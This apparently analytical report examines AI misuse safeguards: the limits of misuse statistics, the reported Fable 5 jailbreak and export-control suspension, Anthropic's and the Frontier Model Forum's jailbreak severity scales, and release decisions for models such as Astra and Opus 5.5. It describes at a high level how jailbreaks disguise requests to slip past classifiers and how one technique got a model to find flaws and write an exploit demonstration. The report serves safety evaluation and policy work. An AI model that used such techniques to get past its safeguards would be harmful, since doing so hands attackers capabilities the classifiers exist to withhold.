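Each of these cases, if accurately reported, proves that people get past safeguards outside the laboratory. We can't calculate a rate from them, because nobody knows how many people tried and failed, or succeeded unnoticed. Suppose a company reports 40 cases in a year. If its monitoring catches 80% of misuse, there were 50 cases in all, and if it catches 10%, there were 400. A rise to 80 reported cases the next year could mean that misuse had doubled, monitoring had improved, or the company had twice as many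 users.

Companies also supply most of the records and choose which to publish. A developer with good monitoring can look worse than one that hardly checks. There is no central record of how open-weight models are used, so if safeguards drive attackers from closed models to open ones, recorded misuse will fall even if total misuse does not.

Evidence from outside the companies is therefore especially valuable. Researchers at three British universities searched more than 100 million posts from underground forums and found that criminals were trying AI but lacked the technical skill to gain much from it, according to Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools*. Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime*, which appears to describe the same research, adds that the major chatbots' safety rules limited harmful answers and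 that most jailbreaks soon stopped working. "Dark AI" services attracted interest but rarely produced working malicious software.

The forum study is some evidence that safeguards hinder ordinary criminals, but it has gaps too, because capable groups have little reason to discuss their methods on a forum. Criminals' lack of skill also offers less protection as models do more of the work themselves.

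Developers could make their own records more useful by publishing how long each account was active before detection, how many prohibited answers it obtained, and what share of planted test cases their monitoring caught. Outsiders could then at least estimate the number of missed cases.

### Whether a few months' delay is worth having

Critics have a strong argument that safeguards on one model achieve little, because attackers can switch to a less guarded one. Attackers who are planning for years can wait six months for an open-weight model to catch up, and Z.ai accepts that it can't control what people do with GLM-5.3 once the weights are public. That model is already useful for attacks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, when given security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered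 to users.

Safeguards can also block defenders. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models in 2026, leading American models refused to help. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If attackers and defenders both use the open-weight model, the main effect of the closed model's safeguards is to drive customers away from its developer.

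The counterargument is that a delay is valuable when defenders use it. UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Suppose defenders use such a model to find 1,000 serious flaws and repair 150 a month. An attacker who got an equally good free model after four months could still exploit 400 of them, but after seven months none would remain. The Firefox result shows that repairs also have to reach users quickly, since an attacker can use a published fix to find the flaw.

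Defenders might get much less done in four months in biology than in cybersecurity. Software companies can fix a flaw in days, whereas a new vaccine or a law on DNA orders can take years. A four-month lag would therefore leave most of the defensive work in biology unfinished, so getting the missing estimate for biology matters more than making the cyber estimate more precise.

Critics who assess one company at a time can also miss what safeguards achieve together. In a hypothetical example, attackers would carry out 100 successful attacks a year with the best closed model, 95 with the second best, and 40 with the best open-weight model. Perfect safeguards on the best model alone would prevent only five attacks, because attackers would switch to the second best, and perfect safeguards on the second best alone would prevent none. Perfect safeguards on both would prevent 60. Either company could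 truthfully report that its own safeguards make little difference while the other's are weak. The remaining 40 attacks would depend on what the developers of open-weight models release.

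## The Fable 5 suspension and the scales for grading jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US government responded to a reported jailbreak by imposing export controls, and Anthropic took two models offline worldwide. Anthropic argued that attackers could get the same help from weaker models. The dispute was therefore about the baseline, meaning the help attackers could get without the jailbreak. Both of the scales for grading jailbreaks that followed include this baseline in their scores.

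### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

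On 12 June, the government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off foreign nationals' access, including for those living in the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

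Export controls are poorly suited to reducing misuse risk because they restrict access by nationality. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept an account while a German hospital's security team lost theirs. In practice, both lost access, and so did every other defender who used Fable 5.

### Whether the bypass mattered

Anthropic bases its case on a re-test in which, it says, many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. It says every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and that the work involved was routine for defenders.

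The government cited national security as its reason for the suspension. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security professionals, interprets this as a fear that jailbreaking a leading model would give offensive cyber capabilities to people who would misuse them. On that view, a bypass is serious even before anyone knows how far it extends, because only the safeguards separate the public model from Mythos 5.

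Outside commentators were also divided. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the Amazon finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", but they cite the case to argue that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous. Resilient Cyber points to the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who reviewed parts of the Amazon report and appears to share Anthropic's view of it. She discussed her review on a podcast.

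Anthropic tested whether other models could produce the outputs in the report. A government worried about Fable 5 would also want to know what else the technique could unlock, and reproducing a few outputs with weaker models cannot show that. Anthropic says the technique exposed no "Mythos-level" capabilities, which would answer the question if an independent tester confirmed it.

The account of the re-test is also Anthropic's own, and the company does not report how often each model succeeded or how much help it received. Suppose Fable 5 found a certain kind of flaw in 90% of attempts and a weaker model found it in 5%. Both "could" find the flaw, but at $5 per attempt, finding one in each of 1,000 programs would cost about $5,600 with Fable 5 and $100,000 with the weaker model. A tester who already knows where a flaw is can also make a weak model look better by pointing it to the right part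 of the code.

Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has summarised their view fairly, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the suspension, though the claim would be more convincing if it came from CAISI itself.

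A short suspension could still have been reasonable while nobody knew how far the bypass extended. Suppose a bypass that unlocked the model's full capability would cause $10 million of damage a day, and a suspension cost users and Anthropic $1 million a day. The suspension would be worthwhile as long as the chance of such a bypass was above 10%. Once testing had lowered the estimated chance to 1%, the expected damage would be $100,000 a day, a tenth of what the suspension cost. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why the speed of testing matters. Anthropic has since promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks, which could shorten the period of uncertainty next time.

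### A wider margin for blocking requests

Anthropic describes the Amazon finding as a jailbreak into Fable 5's "safety margin". The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, to reduce the chance that a dangerous one gets through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In a post published after the relaunch, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

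| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
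| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, investigating incidents | Allow, apart from mistakes |

In a simplified example of how the margin works, a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger. It blocks anything above 60 on an older model and anything above 30 on Fable 5. A jailbreak disguises requests, which lowers their scores by 35 points.

| Request | Normal score | Disguised score | Older model, disguised | Fable 5, disguised |
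|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe attack | 90 | 55 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Routine search for flaws | 45 | 10 | Allowed | Allowed |

The larger margin stops the disguised attack. It also turns the routine search into a reportable jailbreak, because Fable 5 would have blocked that search without the disguise, while the older model allowed it either way. A larger margin can therefore produce more reports of jailbreaks while making the model safer, so a count of jailbreaks is a poor guide to risk. Even with the larger margin, a disguise that lowered scores by 65 points would get the severe attack through as well.

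The vulnerabilities in the Amazon report fit Anthropic's account of the margin fairly well, if other models could find them. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because Anthropic says it blocks models from generating exploits automatically, and it lists exploit development as high-risk. Demonstrating that a flaw is real is less dangerous than building a finished attack tool, and defenders do it routinely, but this demonstration seems closer to the edge of the margin than the rest of the report.

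The rule on finding flaws is probably also hard to apply. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, while letting it find the others. But when a user asks the model to check code, nobody yet knows what flaws the code contains or how hard they are to find, so the classifier has to estimate this from the request and the answer as the model writes it.

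### The new classifier and its cost

Before the relaunch, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that recognises the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the few remaining cases the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but in its post Anthropic claims only that CAISI generally agreed with it about the strength of the safeguards.

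The figure applies to one technique that Anthropic had access to during training. It shows that the company could fix a known vulnerability within three weeks, but not that the next one would take longer to find.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right about the re-test, the new classifier prevents almost no harm from the outputs in the report. Its value would be in stopping someone from developing the technique further and reaching capabilities that only Fable 5 has.

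Anthropic says the new classifier flags legitimate users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but the company does not say how much more often. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also highlights this warning.

The classifiers probably hinder security workers more than other programmers, because ordinary security work resembles an attack. Resilient Cyber says that many security workers are frustrated with them. When its author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks while writing the article, the system switched him to Opus 4.8. This is only one anecdote, but searching for published papers is very different from carrying out an attack.

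### Anthropic's severity scale

Developers and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version in July 2026 as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
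- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

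The highest score for capability gain is 4, for a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good answers. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, explains that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires, so speeding up an attack that was already possible is still a gain.

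The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. But if the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and assigns CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or public the technique is.

Assessors may raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has revealed one very dangerous flaw in widely used software, because nobody can fix it soon, or because it is worse when combined with another known jailbreak. This rule is a sensible precaution in case the formula misses something, but it also means nobody can correct the level when the formula overstates the danger.

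Mitchell's examples from the two ends of the scale are a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and a harmless, tutorial-style demonstration of a common database attack (CJS-0).

### The same output at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the baseline changes a score. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a severe flaw in Log4j, logging software that many Java programs include.

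In the first two of Anthropic's three examples, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical model in December 2021 and gets it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so capability gain is high and the assessor goes on to score the other three axes.

In the third example, someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer as in the earlier examples. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing from the model. Because the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak's rating falls to CJS-0.

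The score of zero measures only what the jailbreak adds, and an unpatched server is still as exposed to Log4Shell as it was in 2021. The jailbreak could still be harmful, because a technique that gets a model to find an old flaw might also get it to find a new one. If it does, the assessor should score the jailbreak on the new flaw.

A severity rating therefore needs a date. A jailbreak might let a leading model find a kind of flaw that no other available model can. If an open-weight model could also find it six months later, the jailbreak's rating would fall to zero even if the developer had done nothing to fix the jailbreak. A reported fall in the average severity of a developer's unresolved jailbreaks could reflect improved safeguards or only the increased capabilities of other models.

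### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Business Standard reports that the Forum plans to test it against different jailbreaks and will take comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

The axes are almost the same as Anthropic's, and Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar. Anthropic was a founding member of the Forum, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that it helped to write the framework. The main differences are in how the scores combine:

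| | Anthropic's scale | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Points for capability gain | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3, as on every other axis |
| Highest score for capability gain | Expert-level work, or a large benefit to experts | About what the model could do without safeguards |
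| Effect of capability gain on the total | Zero ends the scoring | Sets both a floor and a ceiling |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The Forum groups gain and scope as severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery as likelihood. For scope, a jailbreak scores zero if it works for only one action or target, and three if it works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious software. For ease of deployment, it scores zero if a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout, and three if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort. For ease of discovery, it scores zero if an attacker needs very heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure to find it, and three if anyone can look it up.

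The Forum's baseline includes services sold on the black market. Getting a model to flood a website with traffic gives an attacker little, because criminals already sell that service. The score rises if the model makes the attack better than the one for sale. A score of zero means that ordinary security ratings and platform rules should deal with the problem, though the Forum stresses that the problem can still be harmful.

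The definition of the highest gain is less satisfactory. The assessor compares the jailbroken model with other tools to identify the lowest gain, but with the same model without safeguards to identify the highest. A jailbreak that restores all of a weak model's capabilities could fit both definitions. The assessor presumably has to compare the model with other tools first, to avoid giving such a jailbreak the highest rating.

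### Adding scores when risks multiply

Both scales add scores, while the quantities behind a risk usually multiply, as they do in the scenario models. Adding scores can still be correct if each point stands for a fixed multiple. If every point on every axis triples the risk, then a jailbreak with two more points is nine times as dangerous, regardless of where the points come from. In symbols, with $g$, $s$, $d$ and $f$ for the scores on gain, scope, deployment and discovery:

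$$R = R_0 \times k_g^{\,g} \times k_s^{\,s} \times k_d^{\,d} \times k_f^{\,f}$$

Here $R_0$ is the risk from a jailbreak with the lowest score that still counts on each axis, and each $k$ is the factor by which one more point on that axis multiplies the risk. The sum $g+s+d+f$ ranks jailbreaks correctly if all four factors are equal, but can rank them wrongly if the factors differ.

Two hypothetical jailbreaks show how much this matters. Each axis runs from zero to three, and the calculation leaves out the Forum's floor and ceiling.

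| | Public trick with a small gain | Rare technique with a large gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, scope, deployment, discovery | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| Total score | 10 | 7 |
| Relative risk if every point triples it | 59,049 | 2,187 |
| Relative risk if gain multiplies it by 10 and other points double it | 5,120 | 16,000 |

The public trick is 27 times as dangerous as the rare technique under the first assumption. Under the second, the rare technique is about three times as dangerous as the public trick, although its total is three points lower. Anthropic and the Forum would need data on real attacks to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

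The Forum's floor and ceiling may reduce this problem. A low gain would cap the rating, so the public trick could not reach the top of the scale through ease alone. A high gain would keep the rare technique from falling to the bottom. This treats gain as more important than the other three, which seems right for severe attacks.

Adding the scores also causes difficulty when one of them is zero. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing should carry no risk, however broad or easy it is, and both scales handle that case separately. But a jailbreak that scores zero for discoverability can also carry almost no immediate risk, if only a trusted reporter knows the technique, and Anthropic's scale could still rate it highly because of its scores on the other axes. A high rating makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix the jailbreak, since someone else may find it, but the rating then describes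 potential harm more than current risk.

Both scales are modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS scores can mislead. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores. It now uses a decision method that also considers factors such as whether attackers are exploiting a flaw.

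Some security teams also use a system that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Neither jailbreak scale includes such a forecast. Developers could record how many accounts try a known technique each week to see whether interest in it is growing.

Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The developer can't fully score that difference because it depends on what each customer has connected to the model. Most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores for their own circumstances, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't adjust jailbreak scores either.

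### Who sets the baseline

Capability gain can decide the whole rating, so the choice of comparison matters more than any other judgement in the scales. An older scale shows what happens without one. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from an AI security company, scores a jailbreak out of 10:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3T + 0.3F)$$

Here $V$ is the share of AI companies affected, $M$ is the share of models affected, $T$ is the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and $F$ is the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity, so it scores 6.95. None of the four terms measures how harmful the answers are, so a technique that got every model to repeat information from a library book could score 10.

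0DIN's formula accounts for whether a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Such a jailbreak is worse than one that works on a single company's, because attackers can keep using it elsewhere after one company fixes its model. The two newer scales, Anthropic's four axes and the Forum's, leave this out.

Developers who choose the baseline for grading jailbreaks of their own models have a conflict of interest, because they get lower severity ratings by counting more tools as widely available. Of the eight models that Anthropic names in its re-test of the exploit demonstration, five are its own. This doesn't make the result wrong, and the result is more persuasive because Haiku 4.5 is a weak model. But when a company's own models count toward the baseline, each release can lower the severity ratings for jailbreaks of its next model.

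A fair comparison also depends on whether attackers can use the baseline model. If a rival model finds a flaw only after someone jailbreaks it too, treating its help as freely available understates the gain. The baseline should be what an attacker could get from the rival model, given the effort needed to evade its safeguards.

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have much of the expertise needed to grade jailbreaks, but they would be grading failures in their own products. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, whose open-weight models help determine what attackers can already do, are not members.

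Resilient Cyber would prefer that an existing standards group take over the work. Its first choice is OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, which is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project, so he has a stake in the outcome. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the work there would reduce the developers' control but not remove it.

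An independent tester could set the baseline in advance. It would publish a dated list of comparison models, run each one with the same tools and number of attempts, and report whether each model ever succeeded, how often, and at what cost. In the Fable 5 case, this would have let Anthropic and the government argue about the result of a test they had both already accepted. Bounty agreements that keep reports secret would make this harder, since outsiders could not check the gain from an undisclosed jailbreak.

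### Small gains and many users

A scale that gives priority to large gains may miss jailbreaks that help many people slightly. In an invented example, one jailbreak helps 20 skilled groups that each attempt one attack worth $5 million, raising their chance of success from 10% to 30%. Another helps 50,000 petty criminals who each try ten times to steal $2,000 from poorly defended accounts, raising their chance from 10% to 12%.

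| | Skilled groups | Petty criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 500,000 |
| Added chance of success | 20 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $2,000 |
| **Added expected damage** | **$20 million** | **$20 million** |

Both jailbreaks add the same amount of damage, but the second one's capability gain is tiny. An assessor who rounded that gain down to zero would stop before considering how widely the technique had spread. Measuring breadth would not capture that spread, because breadth refers to the kinds of task rather than the number of people.

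When grading a jailbreak, Anthropic asks whether it helps experts as well as novices, so a technique that mainly brings beginners up to the level of an ordinary criminal would tend to score low. This is reasonable if the scale is meant to decide which jailbreaks need an urgent response. It is less suitable for estimating total harm from cybercrime, because unskilled attackers far outnumber skilled ones. Anthropic could estimate that harm separately, using the number of accounts that try the technique and the average loss per victim.

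The moving baseline can also hide gradual increases, much as a series of open-weight releases can become dangerous together even if each adds little. Adding a second rating, measured against the baseline from a fixed date such as January 2026, would show how much the baseline had moved.

### Applying the scales to biology

Anthropic and the Forum designed their scales for cyberattacks, but some of the logic carries over easily to biology. A jailbreak that only gets the model to repeat a textbook adds little risk, and one that anyone can copy is worse than one that takes months to find.

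A scale for biological jailbreaks would need to define capability gain differently. In cyber, Anthropic gives the highest score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts, but biological risk assessments concentrate on novices. A jailbreak with little value to a professional virologist could still be severe if it helped many untrained people overcome the same obstacle.

Breadth also matters less in biology. A criminal who attacks many companies benefits from a technique that works on many kinds of system, but a person trying to cause an epidemic needs only one pathogen. A jailbreak that unlocked every step of a single project would be narrow but extremely dangerous. Anthropic allows assessors to raise a rating, which could cover such a case, but a biological scale should not rely on exceptions for its worst outcomes.

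The scales also barely measure what happens after the model answers. Anthropic's measure of weaponisation concerns skill with AI models, and in a cyberattack the model may do most of the remaining work. In biology, someone still has to obtain materials and carry out the experiments. A biological scale would need an axis for this remaining work, or a jailbreak that gave a complete answer would score too high even if the answer were impractical to use.

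Once a software flaw like Log4Shell is public, defenders can scan for it and install a repair, so the knowledge becomes less useful to attackers as it spreads. A method for making a pathogen does not become less dangerous just because more people know it. If such a method became public, the rating of a jailbreak that reveals it would still correctly fall to zero, because attackers would no longer need the model. But overall risk would be higher, so an official would be wrong to find the low rating reassuring.

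Finding the baseline for a biological jailbreak would also take much longer. In the 18 days that the export controls lasted, Anthropic could give other models the same code and check whether they found the same flaws. Nobody can check a novice's chance of success in a laboratory that way. Even the laboratory trial that ran through the summer of 2025 could not rule out a substantial benefit. The first and most important score would therefore have to come from expert judgement, at least until long after the developer had decided how to respond.

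## How developers turn capability and safeguard results into release decisions

Developers have to make release decisions before anyone can measure the most important quantities. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework for these decisions, and the procedures are similar. The developer first tests a model for hazardous capabilities. If the results cross a capability threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards. The developer then tests those safeguards and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable.

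A threshold could instead be a limit on risk itself, such as a maximum yearly probability of a severe attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that such limits measure risk most directly but are hard to apply because future risk is uncertain. Most companies therefore use capability thresholds, which they can test more easily. However, developers can use a capability threshold to determine only when they need stronger safeguards, not how strong those safeguards must be.

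### What evidence the frameworks ask for

The companies' cyber thresholds differ in wording, but most concern either help for less skilled attackers or attacks that a model can carry out alone:

| Developer | Cyber capability that crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what other public tools allow |
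| Anthropic | Significantly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (first of three) | Breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help |
| OpenAI (Critical level) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |

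The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers must still judge how much help counts as "significant". Most thresholds also focus on unskilled attackers and barely cover skilled, well-funded groups, which could do the most harm.

The three leading developers all leave even more to judgement when assessing the strength of safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, the same rule applies during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed. The rule sets an outcome but doesn't specify the evidence, which could be red-team hours, a blocking rate, restrictions on access or a mixture.

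Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, explains that version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, and it must discuss how any significantly more capable new model changes the previous report. The evidence for safeguards is therefore part of a written argument about total risk.

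Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is the closest of the three to a risk estimate because it refers to expected harm. Taken literally, it would require evidence that safeguards keep the added harm below a severe level. Producing that evidence would depend on the research Shah and colleagues called for on how a jailbreak's difficulty relates to overall risk.

A fixed standard, such as 500 hours of expert testing without a universal jailbreak, would be easier for outsiders to check. It would also give a developer a reason to stop testing at hour 500, and it could be too lenient for a much stronger model. A better rule might require more hours for more capable models, as in the uplift model, where evasion has to take longer as the AI saves an attacker more time.

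In August 2026, OpenAI said it was also rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the aim is to cover training and deployment together.

### OpenAI's decision to release Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI then applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra, and kept much of its training and testing paused until the company met them. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began the release two days later, less than four weeks after the acknowledgement.

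OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

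Tests on unknown flaws are better evidence. Without guidance from the supervising experts, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

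The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI describes its own experts succeeding against one browser and one operating system. Placing Astra above the threshold was therefore partly a judgement, and a cautious one, because a lower rating would have required less protection.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on ExploitBench, and none produced an exploit that counted. Systematic variations on known attacks also failed. Automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added further protections in response. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that got the model to give prohibited help while leaving it able to do the work.

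OpenAI also tested Astra's refusals on their own against attackers that adapt over several messages. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the attempts the attacker is allowed.

ExploitBench links the capability and safeguard results most closely. OpenAI measured the perfect score with the wider access it gives to trusted defenders, while known jailbreaks got no qualifying exploits past the full safeguards. Comparing these results gives an estimate of how much of the capability an attacker can reach, but only with jailbreaks OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI does not report how well Astra performed with the newly found jailbreaks before the company responded to them.

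The remaining steps relied on judgement. OpenAI considered attacks on widely used software, critical infrastructure and international finance, and asked whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time or money each would take. OpenAI's public summary does not estimate how many people would try, how often they would succeed, or how much expected damage would remain. The Safety Advisory Group used a longer internal report to make its recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

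No one has published a number that links capability results to the release decision, and the missing estimates could easily change that decision. Suppose 2% of malicious groups get past the safeguards and 5% of those carry out a severe attack. If 1,000 groups try each year, there will be one severe attack a year on average. If 50 try, there will be one every 20 years. Many people would accept the lower risk but not the higher one, even though the test results would be the same in both cases.

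### Anthropic's decision to release Opus 5.5

Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2 when it released the model in September 2026, according to the model summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

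Opus 5.5 nevertheless has broader safeguards than Opus 5, which Anthropic protects to the CB-1 standard. The broader safeguards also limit dual-use biology research. Anthropic therefore increased protection before the model reached the next threshold, CB-2. This is sensible if the danger grows gradually, because a model just below the threshold may be almost as risky as one just above it.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, also from September, kept the Opus 5 safeguards. It scored 167.93 on Anthropic's general capability index, close to Opus 5.5's 169.12. But Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 much less able to help develop new weapons, partly because it struggled with long, open-ended research. A developer that set safeguards by general capability alone would have missed this difference.

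Anthropic sometimes judges one model by comparing it with another. It ran only automated biology tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, and not the trials with experts and other participants that it uses for leading models. Haiku did better than Opus 5 and the more capable Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. Since stronger models had not reached CB-2, Anthropic concluded that Haiku had not either. Similarly, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards like those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much less capable than Mythos 5.

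These comparisons save a lot of testing, but if Anthropic has underestimated Opus 5.5, it may also have underestimated the smaller models that it cleared by comparison. The RNA result shows that a model can be weaker overall and still stronger at one relevant task.

Anthropic measured how its models performed on biology tests, but it relied on judgment to decide whether that performance would significantly help someone make a weapon and whether the safeguards were enough. The summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 describe automated filters designed to block such help but don't estimate how much the filters reduce the risk. Anthropic usually expresses the combined result in words. For Opus 4.8, it concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations". For Sonnet 5, it called the uplift in chemical and biological weapons "limited", while acknowledging uncertainty.

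Such words can cover very different levels of risk. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of a separate risk, that a model causes harm by acting in ways the company did not intend, from "very low" to "low". A reader cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. A rough numerical range would be more informative, even if it covered several orders of magnitude, because outsiders could dispute it and compare it with the next estimate.

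### Why both kinds of result should be public

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which FAR.AI published in 2025, argues that companies should report both how dangerous a model is without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold up under attack. It uses four models of the time as an example. Because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, they used harmless chemistry questions to estimate dangerous knowledge, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests.

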